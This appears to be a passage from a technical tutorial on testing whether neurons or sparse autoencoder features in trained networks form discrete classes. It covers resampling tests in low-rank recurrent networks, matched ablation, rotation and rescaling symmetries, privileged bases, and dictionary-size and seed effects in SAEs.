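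Testing 24 layers separately requires at least 479 null networks, because the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.002. A single test of the most strongly separated layer requires far fewer. The researcher computes the statistic for every layer of the trained network and of each null network. Because some layers vary more than others, they standardize each layer's values using the mean and standard deviation across all these networks, including the trained one. The highest standardized value in each network then serves as $T$ in the formula above. With 99 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and it needs no further correction for the search across layers.

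## Testing whether a network needs distinct populations to do its task

The tests so far examine how neurons are distributed, but not whether the network depends on that distribution. A resampling test from Srdjan Ostojic's laboratory checks this by replacing all the neurons with random draws from a simpler distribution and measuring how well the new network does its task.

### Neurons as points in connectivity space

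The laboratory designed the test for recurrent networks, whose neurons send signals to one another repeatedly over time. In the notation of Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, the input $x_i$ to neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) + \sum_s I_i^{(s)} u_s(t).$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $I_i^{(s)}$ is the weight with which neuron $i$ receives the external signal $u_s$. The function $\phi$ is tanh, which is steep around zero and flat for large inputs.

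A network of 1,000 neurons has a million connections. In a low-rank network, a few numbers per neuron determine all of them:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} m_i^{(r)} n_j^{(r)}.$$

The neurons communicate only through $R$ shared signals, where $R$ is the rank. The value $n_j^{(r)}$ sets how much neuron $j$ contributes to signal $r$, and $m_i^{(r)}$ sets how strongly that signal drives neuron $i$. With $N_{\text{in}}$ external signals, each neuron is a point in a space of $2R + N_{\text{in}}$ dimensions, and its coordinates are called loadings. A rank-one network with four external signals has six loadings per neuron.

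In a rank-one network, the single shared signal $\kappa$ follows

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\phi(x_i).$$

The sum is an average over neurons, so in a large network it depends only on how the loadings are distributed. Another set of neurons with loadings drawn from the same distribution should therefore do the task equally well.

Training can produce something similar in networks without this restriction. Valente (2022) reports that in unrestricted networks trained on three tasks, a matrix of rank 5 or less could replace the learned part of the connections without loss of performance.

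### The resampling test

Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023), in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, describe the steps:

1. Train a low-rank network and collect the loadings of all its neurons.
2. Fit a mixture of $K$ normal distributions to the loadings and assign each neuron to a cluster. With $K=1$, all neurons form one cluster.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of each cluster, and draw new neurons from normal distributions with those values.
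4. Build a network from the new neurons and measure its performance.
5. Increase $K$ until the new networks perform about as well as the trained one.

With $K=1$, the null model is the Gaussian cloud with matched covariance from earlier sections, but the statistic is now task performance. This is an advantage over BIC, which adds components for any skew or heavy tail, because a departure from the normal distribution now affects the result only if the network needs it to do the task.

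In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest rank and number of populations a network needed to solve each of five tasks.

| Task | Rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which way a field of dots is moving | 1 | 1 |
| Combine evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
| Compare two frequencies separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
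| Judge one of two features, depending on a context cue | 1 | 2 |
| Decide whether two items separated by a delay match | 2 | 2 |

Memory alone did not require a second population, since the frequency task, which involves memory, needed only a higher rank. The two tasks that did require one call for flexible responses, because the correct answer to the same stimulus depends on a cue or an earlier item. In later experiments, raising the rank did not remove the need for a second population in the context task.

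The number of populations also depends on the solution that training finds. With different training settings, one of the team's networks solved the context task with three populations, plus a fourth whose neurons took no part. Barbosa and colleagues trained a rank-one network on a version with three possible answers (left, right and no response), and the network needed at least three populations. Two each passed on one stimulus, and the third provided negative feedback that held the output at zero when the correct answer was no response.

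Networks can perform a task equally well with different amounts of structure. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, trained networks to reproduce the muscle activity of a reaching monkey and varied how much training reshaped the recurrent connections. All the networks reproduced the muscle signals about equally well. When the connections stayed random, the neurons' input currents followed a Gaussian distribution, and more reshaping made that distribution less Gaussian. The networks that best matched recordings from motor cortex had only slightly reshaped connections.

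### What a second population adds

A short calculation shows why one Gaussian population cannot switch between two stimuli, A and B. Suppose all loadings have a mean of zero and the context weights are uncorrelated with $n$. In a large network, the average in the equation for $\kappa$ then becomes

$$g\,(\sigma_{nm}\kappa + \sigma_{nA}v_A + \sigma_{nB}v_B),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the strengths of the stimuli, each $\sigma$ is the covariance between $n$ and another loading, and $g$ is the average slope of $\phi$, called the gain. A context cue can lower the gain by pushing neurons onto the flat part of tanh. But the gain multiplies both stimuli, so the cue cannot favour one over the other.

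In a network with two populations, each has its own gain. Suppose the first population passes on only type A stimuli and the second only type B. If the cue for context 1 reaches only the second population, through weights with a standard deviation of 5, that population's gain falls from about 1 to 0.16. Weak type A stimuli then have about six times the effect of equally strong type B stimuli. A cue for context 2 that reaches only the first population has the opposite effect.

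Beiran and colleagues show that more populations also allow more stable states, in which a network can remain without input and so store a memory. For one population of rank one with zero means,

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = \kappa\,[\sigma_{nm}\,g(\kappa) - 1].$$

The gain $g(\kappa)$ falls steadily as $\kappa$ moves away from zero. If $\sigma_{nm}$ is above 1, the bracket is therefore zero at exactly one value of $\kappa$ on each side of zero, which gives two stable states. With $\sigma_{nm} = 1.65$ and a standard deviation of 1 for $m$, these states are at about $\kappa = \pm 1$. Beiran and colleagues found that a single population has at most one such pair at any rank.

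A second population adds another term to the bracket, which can then rise before it falls. Suppose $m$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one population and 3 in the other, and their covariances $\sigma_{nm}$, weighted by each population's share of the neurons, are 2 and −1.5. The network then has three stable states, at zero and about ±2.1. With enough populations, a network of rank $R$ can have any number of stable states and approximate almost any system of $R$ interacting variables.

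### Populations without classes

These populations don't have to be classes. In both examples, all the populations have the same mean, and no sparse region separates them. In the three-state network, a narrow cloud of neurons lies inside a broad one, and in the switching network, two long clouds cross at the origin. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, explicitly allow clusters that differ only in shape, so their requirement for a cluster is weaker than the requirement for a class.

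The test can also reject a single Gaussian when the neurons form a continuum. For example, each neuron could have an angle $\theta$, with the angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. The weights for contexts 1 and 2 would have standard deviations of $5\sin\theta$ and $5\cos\theta$. At each angle, the covariance of $n$ with the weights for A would be $\cos\theta - 0.56\sin\theta$, and its covariance with the weights for B would be $\sin\theta - 0.56\cos\theta$. For weak stimuli, the effects of B would then cancel in context 1 and the effects of A would cancel in context 2, so the network would switch perfectly.

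A network whose neurons are drawn from a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance passes on both stimuli equally in either context. If the neurons are drawn from a mixture that divides them at 45 degrees, the relevant stimulus has about three times the effect of the other, and finer divisions come closer to perfect switching. Performance would therefore improve as components were added, and a researcher might conclude that the network needs distinct populations even though its neurons are spread evenly over the range. To avoid this mistake, the researcher should also draw new neurons from a graded model, such as a curve fitted through the loadings with noise around it. If those networks do the task as well as networks drawn from the mixture, the result does not support discrete classes.

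Barbosa and colleagues looked in the auditory cortex of rats for the populations their network predicted. They sorted 130 neurons by their activity before the stimulus. Of these, 48 fired significantly less in one context, 36 in the other, and 46 showed no significant difference. The first two groups passed on the relevant stimulus more selectively than groups formed after shuffling the trials ($p = 0.03$ and $p = 0.004$), while the remaining neurons did not. This supports a link between context and selection. But the groups were defined by a significance cutoff, and a population whose sensitivity to context varies continuously could give the same result.

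### Dimensionality and cell types

Posani's team showed that tight clusters limit the number of dimensions in a population's activity. In *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, Langdon and Engel (2025) reason from dimensions to cell types instead. They proved that, for a class of recurrent networks, the number of functional cell types approaches $n$ as the variance beyond the first $n$ principal components of the firing rates goes to zero. They report that trained networks and recordings from across the mouse brain support this, and conclude that random mixtures of responses arise only when activity is high-dimensional.

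The relevant number is the embedding dimension, which is how many straight axes the activity needs. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension, which reflects the variables the activity encodes. Suppose all neurons respond to one variable $z$ between −1 and 1, each with a rate of $\max(0, z-b)$ for its own threshold $b$. The intrinsic dimension is 1, but every new threshold adds an axis because its response is not a weighted sum of the responses at other thresholds. If the rates fit exactly into three dimensions, there can be at most three thresholds, and so at most three types of neuron.

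This argument holds only if the leftover variance is extremely small. If the thresholds and $z$ are both spread evenly from −1 to 1, the first two dimensions account for 99.5 per cent of the total squared activity, even though the thresholds form a continuum. A researcher who dismissed the remaining 0.5 per cent as noise would wrongly infer two types.

The distinction also explains how low-dimensional activity can coexist with neurons that each respond to every variable the network tracks. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) trained networks to keep running totals of $D$ signals. The activity stayed close to a $D$-dimensional surface, yet each neuron carried information about all the totals to varying degrees. With nonlinear neurons, such a surface can be curved, which makes its embedding dimension higher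 than $D$. Langdon and Engel's result depends on the nonlinearity, so it does not apply to linear networks.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Ostojic and Fusi describe a feed-forward layer in the same way, with one row per neuron that holds its input and output weights. The neurons of an MLP layer therefore have a connectivity space too. But nobody appears to have published the resampling test for a transformer, and there are serious obstacles to running it.

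In the smallest GPT-2 model, each neuron has 768 input and 768 output weights, so it is a point in 1,536 dimensions, but a layer has only 3,072 neurons. A single covariance matrix has about 1.2 million separate entries. If a mixture split the layer into two equal clusters, each would have too few neurons for a full-rank covariance matrix. Drawing weights from the mixture would also add noise, which largely averages out when thousands of neurons share a handful of loadings.

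A language model's neurons are also less interchangeable. Resampling would replace a neuron that detects one particular word with a random blend of weights, so a layer drawn from a single Gaussian would probably fail whether or not the original neurons formed classes. Recovering the model's performance with a mixture of only a few Gaussians would be informative.

The same difficulty arises in unrestricted recurrent networks. Ostojic's group found that resampling breaks the correlation between the learned connections and the initial random ones. Losing this correlation can harm performance even when the task needs only one population.

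### Matched ablation

A simpler test works in any network. The researcher removes the neurons of a proposed class and compares the damage with that from removing similar neurons outside it:

1. Choose the members of the class without using the data that will measure the damage.
2. For each member, pick a neuron outside the class from the same layer, with a similar firing rate and a similar output weight norm. Repeat this to form $B$ control sets.
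3. Remove the class by fixing each member's activation at its average value, and measure how much the model's loss rises on new text. Do the same for every control set.
4. Compute $p = (1+b)/(1+B)$, where $b$ is the number of control sets that do at least as much damage as the class.

The matching matters because removing neurons that add more to the residual stream usually does more damage. If damage grows with the square of a neuron's contribution, removing a class whose output weights have twice the norm does four times the damage, even if the class has no special role. If a class is defined by unusually large output weight norms, there may be no matching neurons outside it, and this test then cannot separate the effect of the class from the effect of the norm.

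Controls can show that a plausible explanation is wrong, even in small networks. In a task that combined two senses, Ostojic's group found neurons that responded strongly to context, but removing them reduced performance about as much as removing neurons at random.

A class can pass this test even if it is an arbitrary cut through a continuum. Suppose the neurons have the evenly spread score from the introduction, cut at 0.5, and removing a neuron does damage equal to its score. Removing a neuron from the upper half then does three times as much damage, on average, as removing one from the lower half. With enough neurons, the test would give a very low p-value even if the controls matched perfectly on firing rate, weight norm and layer.

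The researcher should therefore remove neurons one at a time, or in small groups with similar scores, and plot the damage against the score. If a class determines the damage, the plot has a step, because removing any member causes similar damage whatever its score, and removing a neuron just outside the class causes much less. In the graded example, removing neurons with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 causes an average damage of 0.55, and removing those between 0.4 and 0.5 causes 0.45, so the large difference between the two halves comes mostly from neurons far from the cut.

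Errors in the score can make a real step look like a slope by moving some neurons to the wrong side of the boundary. Computing the score separately on two halves of the text, as in the sibling test, shows whether the errors are large enough to do this. Removing neurons one at a time can hide a role that a group shares, because the remaining members may compensate, so the researcher also needs to remove groups of different sizes.

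## How rotation and rescaling change the neuron population

In the tests so far, each row of the property table describes one neuron. But a neuron is only one of the directions along which a researcher can measure a layer's activity. A full set of such directions is a basis, and every layer has infinitely many bases. A population that has classes in one basis may have none in another. Researchers can also change a network's weights without changing its function, and some of these changes create or remove apparent classes.

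### Why neurons are a privileged basis

A basis is privileged if the architecture treats its directions differently from all others. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ does this because it acts on each neuron's input separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices $A$ can transform the inputs $\mathbf{z}$ to the nonlinearity in a way that the next layer can undo. This requires a matrix $B$ with

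$$\sigma(A\mathbf{z}) = B\,\sigma(\mathbf{z}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{z}.$$

Without a nonlinearity, any invertible $A$ works. With ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, $A$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. With the S-shaped sigmoid function, $A$ can only reorder the neurons.

An example with two neurons shows why a rotation fails. ReLU turns the inputs $(z_1, z_2) = (1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ into the same vector, $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, the two units receive $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and ReLU gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(2.12, 0)$. No matrix $B$ can map $(1, 0)$ to both of these vectors, so the next layer cannot undo the rotation.

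Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on small image classifiers with an accuracy of about 87 per cent. They transformed the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

### How a rotation removes classes

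Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Half have an activation of 1 on tokens in French and 0 elsewhere, and the other half respond in the same way to tokens inside quotation marks. Each condition holds for 5 per cent of tokens, independently of the other. A regression on the two conditions gives every neuron two coefficients, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_Q$, and a selectivity index

$$s = \frac{|\beta_F| - |\beta_Q|}{|\beta_F| + |\beta_Q|}.$$

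The index is 1 for the French neurons and −1 for the quotation neurons, with nothing in between.

Now pair each French neuron, with activation $a_1$, with a quotation neuron, with activation $a_2$, and describe the pair by two new units:

$$u = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Each new unit responds equally strongly to French and to quotation marks, so all 1,000 have an index of 0 and the histogram no longer shows two classes. The units also look less sparse, since the kurtosis of their activations over tokens falls from 18.1 to 10.5. But the rotation loses no information, because we can recover the original activations using $a_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $a_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$.

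On a plot of $\beta_F$ against $\beta_Q$, the new units still form two groups, one of sums and one of differences, because every pair rotated by the same angle. If each pair instead rotates by its own random angle, the coefficients spread evenly around a circle, so two perfectly separated classes become a continuum even though the layer's activity is the same.

### The random-rotation control

A researcher can test whether classes depend on the neuron basis by recomputing every property on randomly rotated axes. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied this idea to AlexNet, an image network, to test an earlier claim that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. It counted how many different visual concepts had a matching unit in one layer, then rotated the layer's activity at random and counted again. The number of matched concepts fell by 80 per cent, although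 a network that undoes the rotation in its next step computes exactly the same function. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

Godfrey's team linked this drop to the activation function. Rotation made units harder to interpret in a standard ResNet-50, but not in a modified ResNet-50 or another image network, neither of which applies an activation function where the team measured the units.

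For a test of neuron classes, the control has four steps:

1. Divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, so that a few neurons with large activations do not dominate every rotated axis.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and compute the rotated activations $\mathbf{a}' = Q\mathbf{a}$ for every token.
3. Recompute the properties, repeat the whole search for classes, and record a statistic such as the depth of the deepest gap.
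4. Repeat with many matrices and rank the original result among the rotated ones, as in the randomisation test for null networks.

Properties computed from the output weights alone are still defined after rotation, because each rotated unit's output vector is a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors. A rotated unit's activation combines many neurons' nonlinear responses, so no single input vector determines it, and properties that depend on input weights, such as the cosine between input and output weights, have no exact counterpart.

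The control works well for sparse neurons. Suppose 100 of 1,000 independent neurons have a kurtosis of 18 and the other 900 have a kurtosis of 3. After a random rotation, each unit contains a little of every neuron, and the average kurtosis is

$$3 + 100 \times 15 \times \frac{3}{1000 \times 1002} \approx 3.004.$$

The separate class disappears after rotation, which shows that it is specific to the neurons' axes. But the rotated units would also have kurtosis near 3 if the kurtosis of the 1,000 neurons were spread evenly from 3 to 18, so this control can't distinguish a class from a continuum.

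For tuning coefficients, the control is almost the same as the Gaussian cloud with matched covariance. Each rotated unit's coefficients are a weighted sum of all the neurons' coefficients, so in a large layer they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a covariance that matches the spread of the original coefficients around zero. Comparing neurons with this control can therefore make a non-Gaussian continuum look like discrete classes, just as comparing them with the Gaussian cloud can.

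### Privileged axes in the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so in principle its coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose a researcher rotates the stream by an orthogonal matrix $R$ and also rotates every weight vector that reads from it or writes to it. A neuron with input weights $\mathbf{w}$ then computes

$$(R\mathbf{w}) \cdot (R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x},$$

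exactly as before. The rest of the network is also unaffected if its normalisation treats all directions alike.

In practice, a few coordinates of the residual stream stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream has 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch, and found 20 to 60 outliers in a typical layer. They also computed the kurtosis of the 1,280 values for each token (a neuron's kurtosis, by contrast, describes one neuron over many tokens). If features point in random directions, the per-token kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same stream along randomly rotated axes.

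They then searched for the cause of the outliers. Standard layer normalisation depends slightly on the coordinates, but the outliers remained when they used a version that does not. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward pass are an unlikely explanation. They also trained two models with rotations built in. In one, the layers shared a randomly rotated basis, and the outliers appeared in that basis instead of the stream's own. In the other, every read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so the transformer does not need these axes.

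Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the usual optimiser, causes the privileged basis, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. They did not consider this proven. Caples and Neuhaus followed up directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps do not depend on the basis. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

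The finding also holds for larger models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a kurtosis of 140 in GPT-2 models trained with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so its lack of outliers could have reflected poorer training. The team then built a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in a rotated basis. Together with a change to attention, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. *S2D* (2026) therefore describes the extreme magnitudes as mainly artefacts of optimisation. But the optimiser isn't the only influence. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that scaling down what each layer adds to the stream also reduced outliers in 130-million-parameter models.

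A researcher who used the stream's coordinates as units might therefore find a small, well-separated class of outliers. The gap would be real, but the class would result more from how Adam stores weights than from how the model processes text.

### Scale and sign

The rescaling that ReLU allows can produce false classes among neurons too. For any positive $c$,

$$\text{ReLU}(c\,z)\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{c} = \text{ReLU}(z)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}},$$

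so a researcher can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$ without changing what the network computes.

Suppose 1,000 ReLU neurons all have input and output weight vectors with norms near 1. Applying this rescaling to 500 of them with $c = 4$ doesn't change the network's function, but it splits the histogram of input norms into two peaks, at 1 and 4, with an empty gap between them. The sum of the squared input and output norms also splits the neurons into two groups, with values of about 2 and 16. The product of the two norms stays near 1 for all the neurons, so it correctly indicates a single group.

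Such differences can arise without anyone rescaling the network. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity $|\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}|^2 + b_{\text{in}}^2 - |\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}|^2$ keeps its initial value for every ReLU neuron. Two groups of neurons that start with different values will therefore still differ after training, whatever they have learned. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the difference, and Adam does not preserve it exactly.

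Rescaling only approximately preserves a neuron's contribution under GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2. If a neuron's input doubles and its output weights halve, an input that was originally 1 contributes 0.98 instead of 0.84. The input norm of a GELU neuron also affects how sharply the neuron switches on, so it carries some information.

In gated neurons, multiplying the linear input weights by any nonzero $c$, including negative values, and dividing the output weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, because the activation is proportional to the linear term. Setting $c = -1$ flips the sign of both vectors, so the sign of the cosine between gate and output weights is uninformative on its own, as Gerstner and Schütze point out.

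Suppose every neuron's gate–output cosine has an absolute value of about 0.6, and chance at initialisation decides its sign. The histogram has peaks at 0.6 and −0.6 and nothing between them, but there is only one class. Gerstner and Schütze use the absolute value, which merges the peaks. A researcher who also wants to use the cosine between gate and linear input weights can instead flip each neuron whose gate–output cosine is negative. This preserves the relative sign of the two cosines, which taking both absolute values would discard.

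Gerstner and Schütze observed that many gated neurons have much larger activations in one direction than in the other. Flipping a neuron's signs reverses that direction, so a histogram of skew could also show two peaks that don't reflect separate classes. The table lists the properties that each change affects.

| Change that preserves the function | Alters | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron: input weights and bias times $c$, output weights divided by $c$ ($c > 0$) | Both norms, bias, mean input | Product of the norms, all cosines, skew, kurtosis, share of tokens on which the neuron is active |
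| Gated neuron: signs of linear input and output weights flipped | Signs of the gate–input and gate–output cosines, of the mean activation and of its skew | Norms, cosine between linear input and output weights, kurtosis |
| Whole residual stream rotated | Individual entries of the weight vectors | Norms, all cosines, all activation statistics |

Before searching for classes, a researcher can apply random rotations and rescalings and recompute the table. Any gap that appears or moves is not a property of the function the network computes.

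### Circuits in the neuron basis

A privileged basis makes a network more likely to use single neurons for distinct purposes, but does not guarantee this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many units a language model needs for a simple grammatical task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and compared its scores for the singular and plural forms of the next verb. The task had four versions, each with 300 sentence pairs for choosing units and 40 for testing.

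For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two scores and kept the top $k$ as the circuit. They fixed all other units at their average activations and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the difference in scores and "nothing" means that every unit is fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The same ratio for the model without the circuit should be 0.

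Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result, which matched circuits made of SAE features. This count includes a neuron once for each token where it matters. Two Gemma 2 models showed similar patterns.

The factor of 100 is consistent with a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the output also has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Randomly rotating the neurons' activations and searching for circuits again would separate the effect of the basis from that of the number of dimensions.

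In a second experiment, the chat version of the model named the capital of the state that contains a given city. For a question about Dallas, the team found 257 neurons with large effects. They picked 23 and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 questions, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

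These results support using neurons as the rows of a property table, because the model's output depends on the effects of single neurons. But they do not show that neurons form classes. The circuit consists of the top $k$ neurons in a ranking, and the effects could decline gradually past the cutoff. The six groups came from the researchers' reading of the neurons' descriptions, with no test for gaps between the groups.

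### Why few features match a single neuron

SAE features usually do not correspond to single neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about one million features on the middle of the residual stream in the large language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They then computed the correlation between each feature in a random sample and every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

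One possible reason is that a feature combines several neurons. If it is an equal sum of $n$ independent neurons with the same variance, its correlation with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.3 for eleven neurons. Another is that a neuron responds to several things. If it fires whenever the feature does and also on ten other kinds of token that are just as rare, the correlation is again about 0.3. Attention also writes to the stream, so some features may not come from neurons at all.

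This result is compatible with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found. Two hundred neurons can control the choice between a singular and a plural verb even if none of them matches one feature, because the circuit depends only on their combined effect. The studies also used different models and asked different questions.

Features and neurons suit different purposes. When Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, another language model could explain and predict the features' activations much better. But their autoencoders explained at least about 65 per cent of the variance in the stream, whereas a layer's neurons account for its output exactly. SAE training settings also affect which features a researcher obtains, as the next section discusses.

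So a result for neurons does not establish the same result for features. If each neuron mixes about eleven features, its properties are a blend of theirs. Two classes of features could then produce a continuum of neurons, much as the random rotation turned French and quotation neurons into a circle.

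## Classes among sparse autoencoder features

Unlike a model's neurons, its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features depend on how a researcher trains the autoencoder. Classes among the features could therefore come from the model or from the researcher's training choices.

### The loss and the features it allows

A standard SAE, which uses ReLU, turns a layer's activity $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations $f_i$ and computes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from them. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained it to minimise

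$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,|\mathbf{d}_i|\,\right],$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The second term is an L1 penalty, which makes activity costly. Without the factor $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, with no change in the reconstruction.

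The penalty also sets a minimum strength for a feature. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $c$ to the activity, and one feature points in exactly that direction. If the feature contributes a length $p$, the loss is $(c-p)^2 + \lambda p$, which is lowest at

$$p = \max(0,\ c - \lambda/2).$$

Every contribution is too short by $\lambda/2$, and a concept with an effect weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets no feature, so raising $\lambda$ removes rows from the table. Other designs limit the number of active features instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.

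Features' properties also depend on the size of the dictionary (the full set of features). Templeton's team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Dividing the number active per token by the number of features gives their average frequency, which is below 1 in 3,500 tokens in the smallest dictionary and below 1 in 110,000 in the largest. Pooling two dictionaries could therefore produce two peaks in a histogram of log frequency, even if both describe the same activity.

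Many features in the large dictionaries were dead, which the team defined as not firing on any of 10 million tokens. The shares in the three SAEs were about 2, 35 and 65 per cent. This group has no natural boundary, because whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being counted as dead, and some of the features counted as dead would fire in a larger sample.

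### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, with one responding to the letters, one to the digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The team called this feature splitting.

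An SAE can divide common concepts finely while it still has no features for rare ones, because splitting a common concept can lower the loss more than adding a rare one. Suppose a concept has two equally common variants, each a vector of length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. A single feature that points midway between them captures 90 per cent of either variant's squared length, leaving an error of 0.1. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a second feature would remove that error each time the concept occurs. Using the second feature for a missing concept of the same length would instead remove an error of 1 each time the missing concept occurs. Splitting therefore lowers the loss more if the first concept is over ten times as frequent as the missing one.

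Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar bias towards common features in simulated data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When the directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Differences in frequency do not fully explain the poor recovery, because when every direction had a frequency of 1 in 160, the same three designs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. An SAE that reconstructs the activity well could therefore miss a class of rare features.

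Splitting can also create clusters. If 1,000 concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, a dictionary of 1,000 features can give each concept one feature, and the directions form no groups. In a dictionary of 10,000, each concept might have ten features with cosines of 0.8 between them. A clustering algorithm would then find 1,000 tight bundles with clear gaps, and if each feature split again in a larger dictionary, it could find 10,000. The gaps are real in each dictionary, but the number of clusters depends on how many features the researcher chose.

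In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives the right units. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others improved it only when they replaced similar features already there. The team also trained an SAE on the decoder vectors of another SAE. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so features in a large dictionary need not be elementary.

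Composite features can make separate classes of features look like a continuum. If features for professions and features for countries formed two groups, a feature that combined a profession with a country would lie between them. Many such combinations in a larger dictionary could fill the gap between the groups.

### Agreement between seeds

The random seed also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models and several SAE designs, though ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that an SAE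 gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete and universal list of the model's features.

TopK autoencoders recovered directions best in Korznikov's simulations but were the less stable type in real models, so their success on simulated data may not carry over. The simulated directions were active independently of one another, whereas concepts in language tend to occur together.

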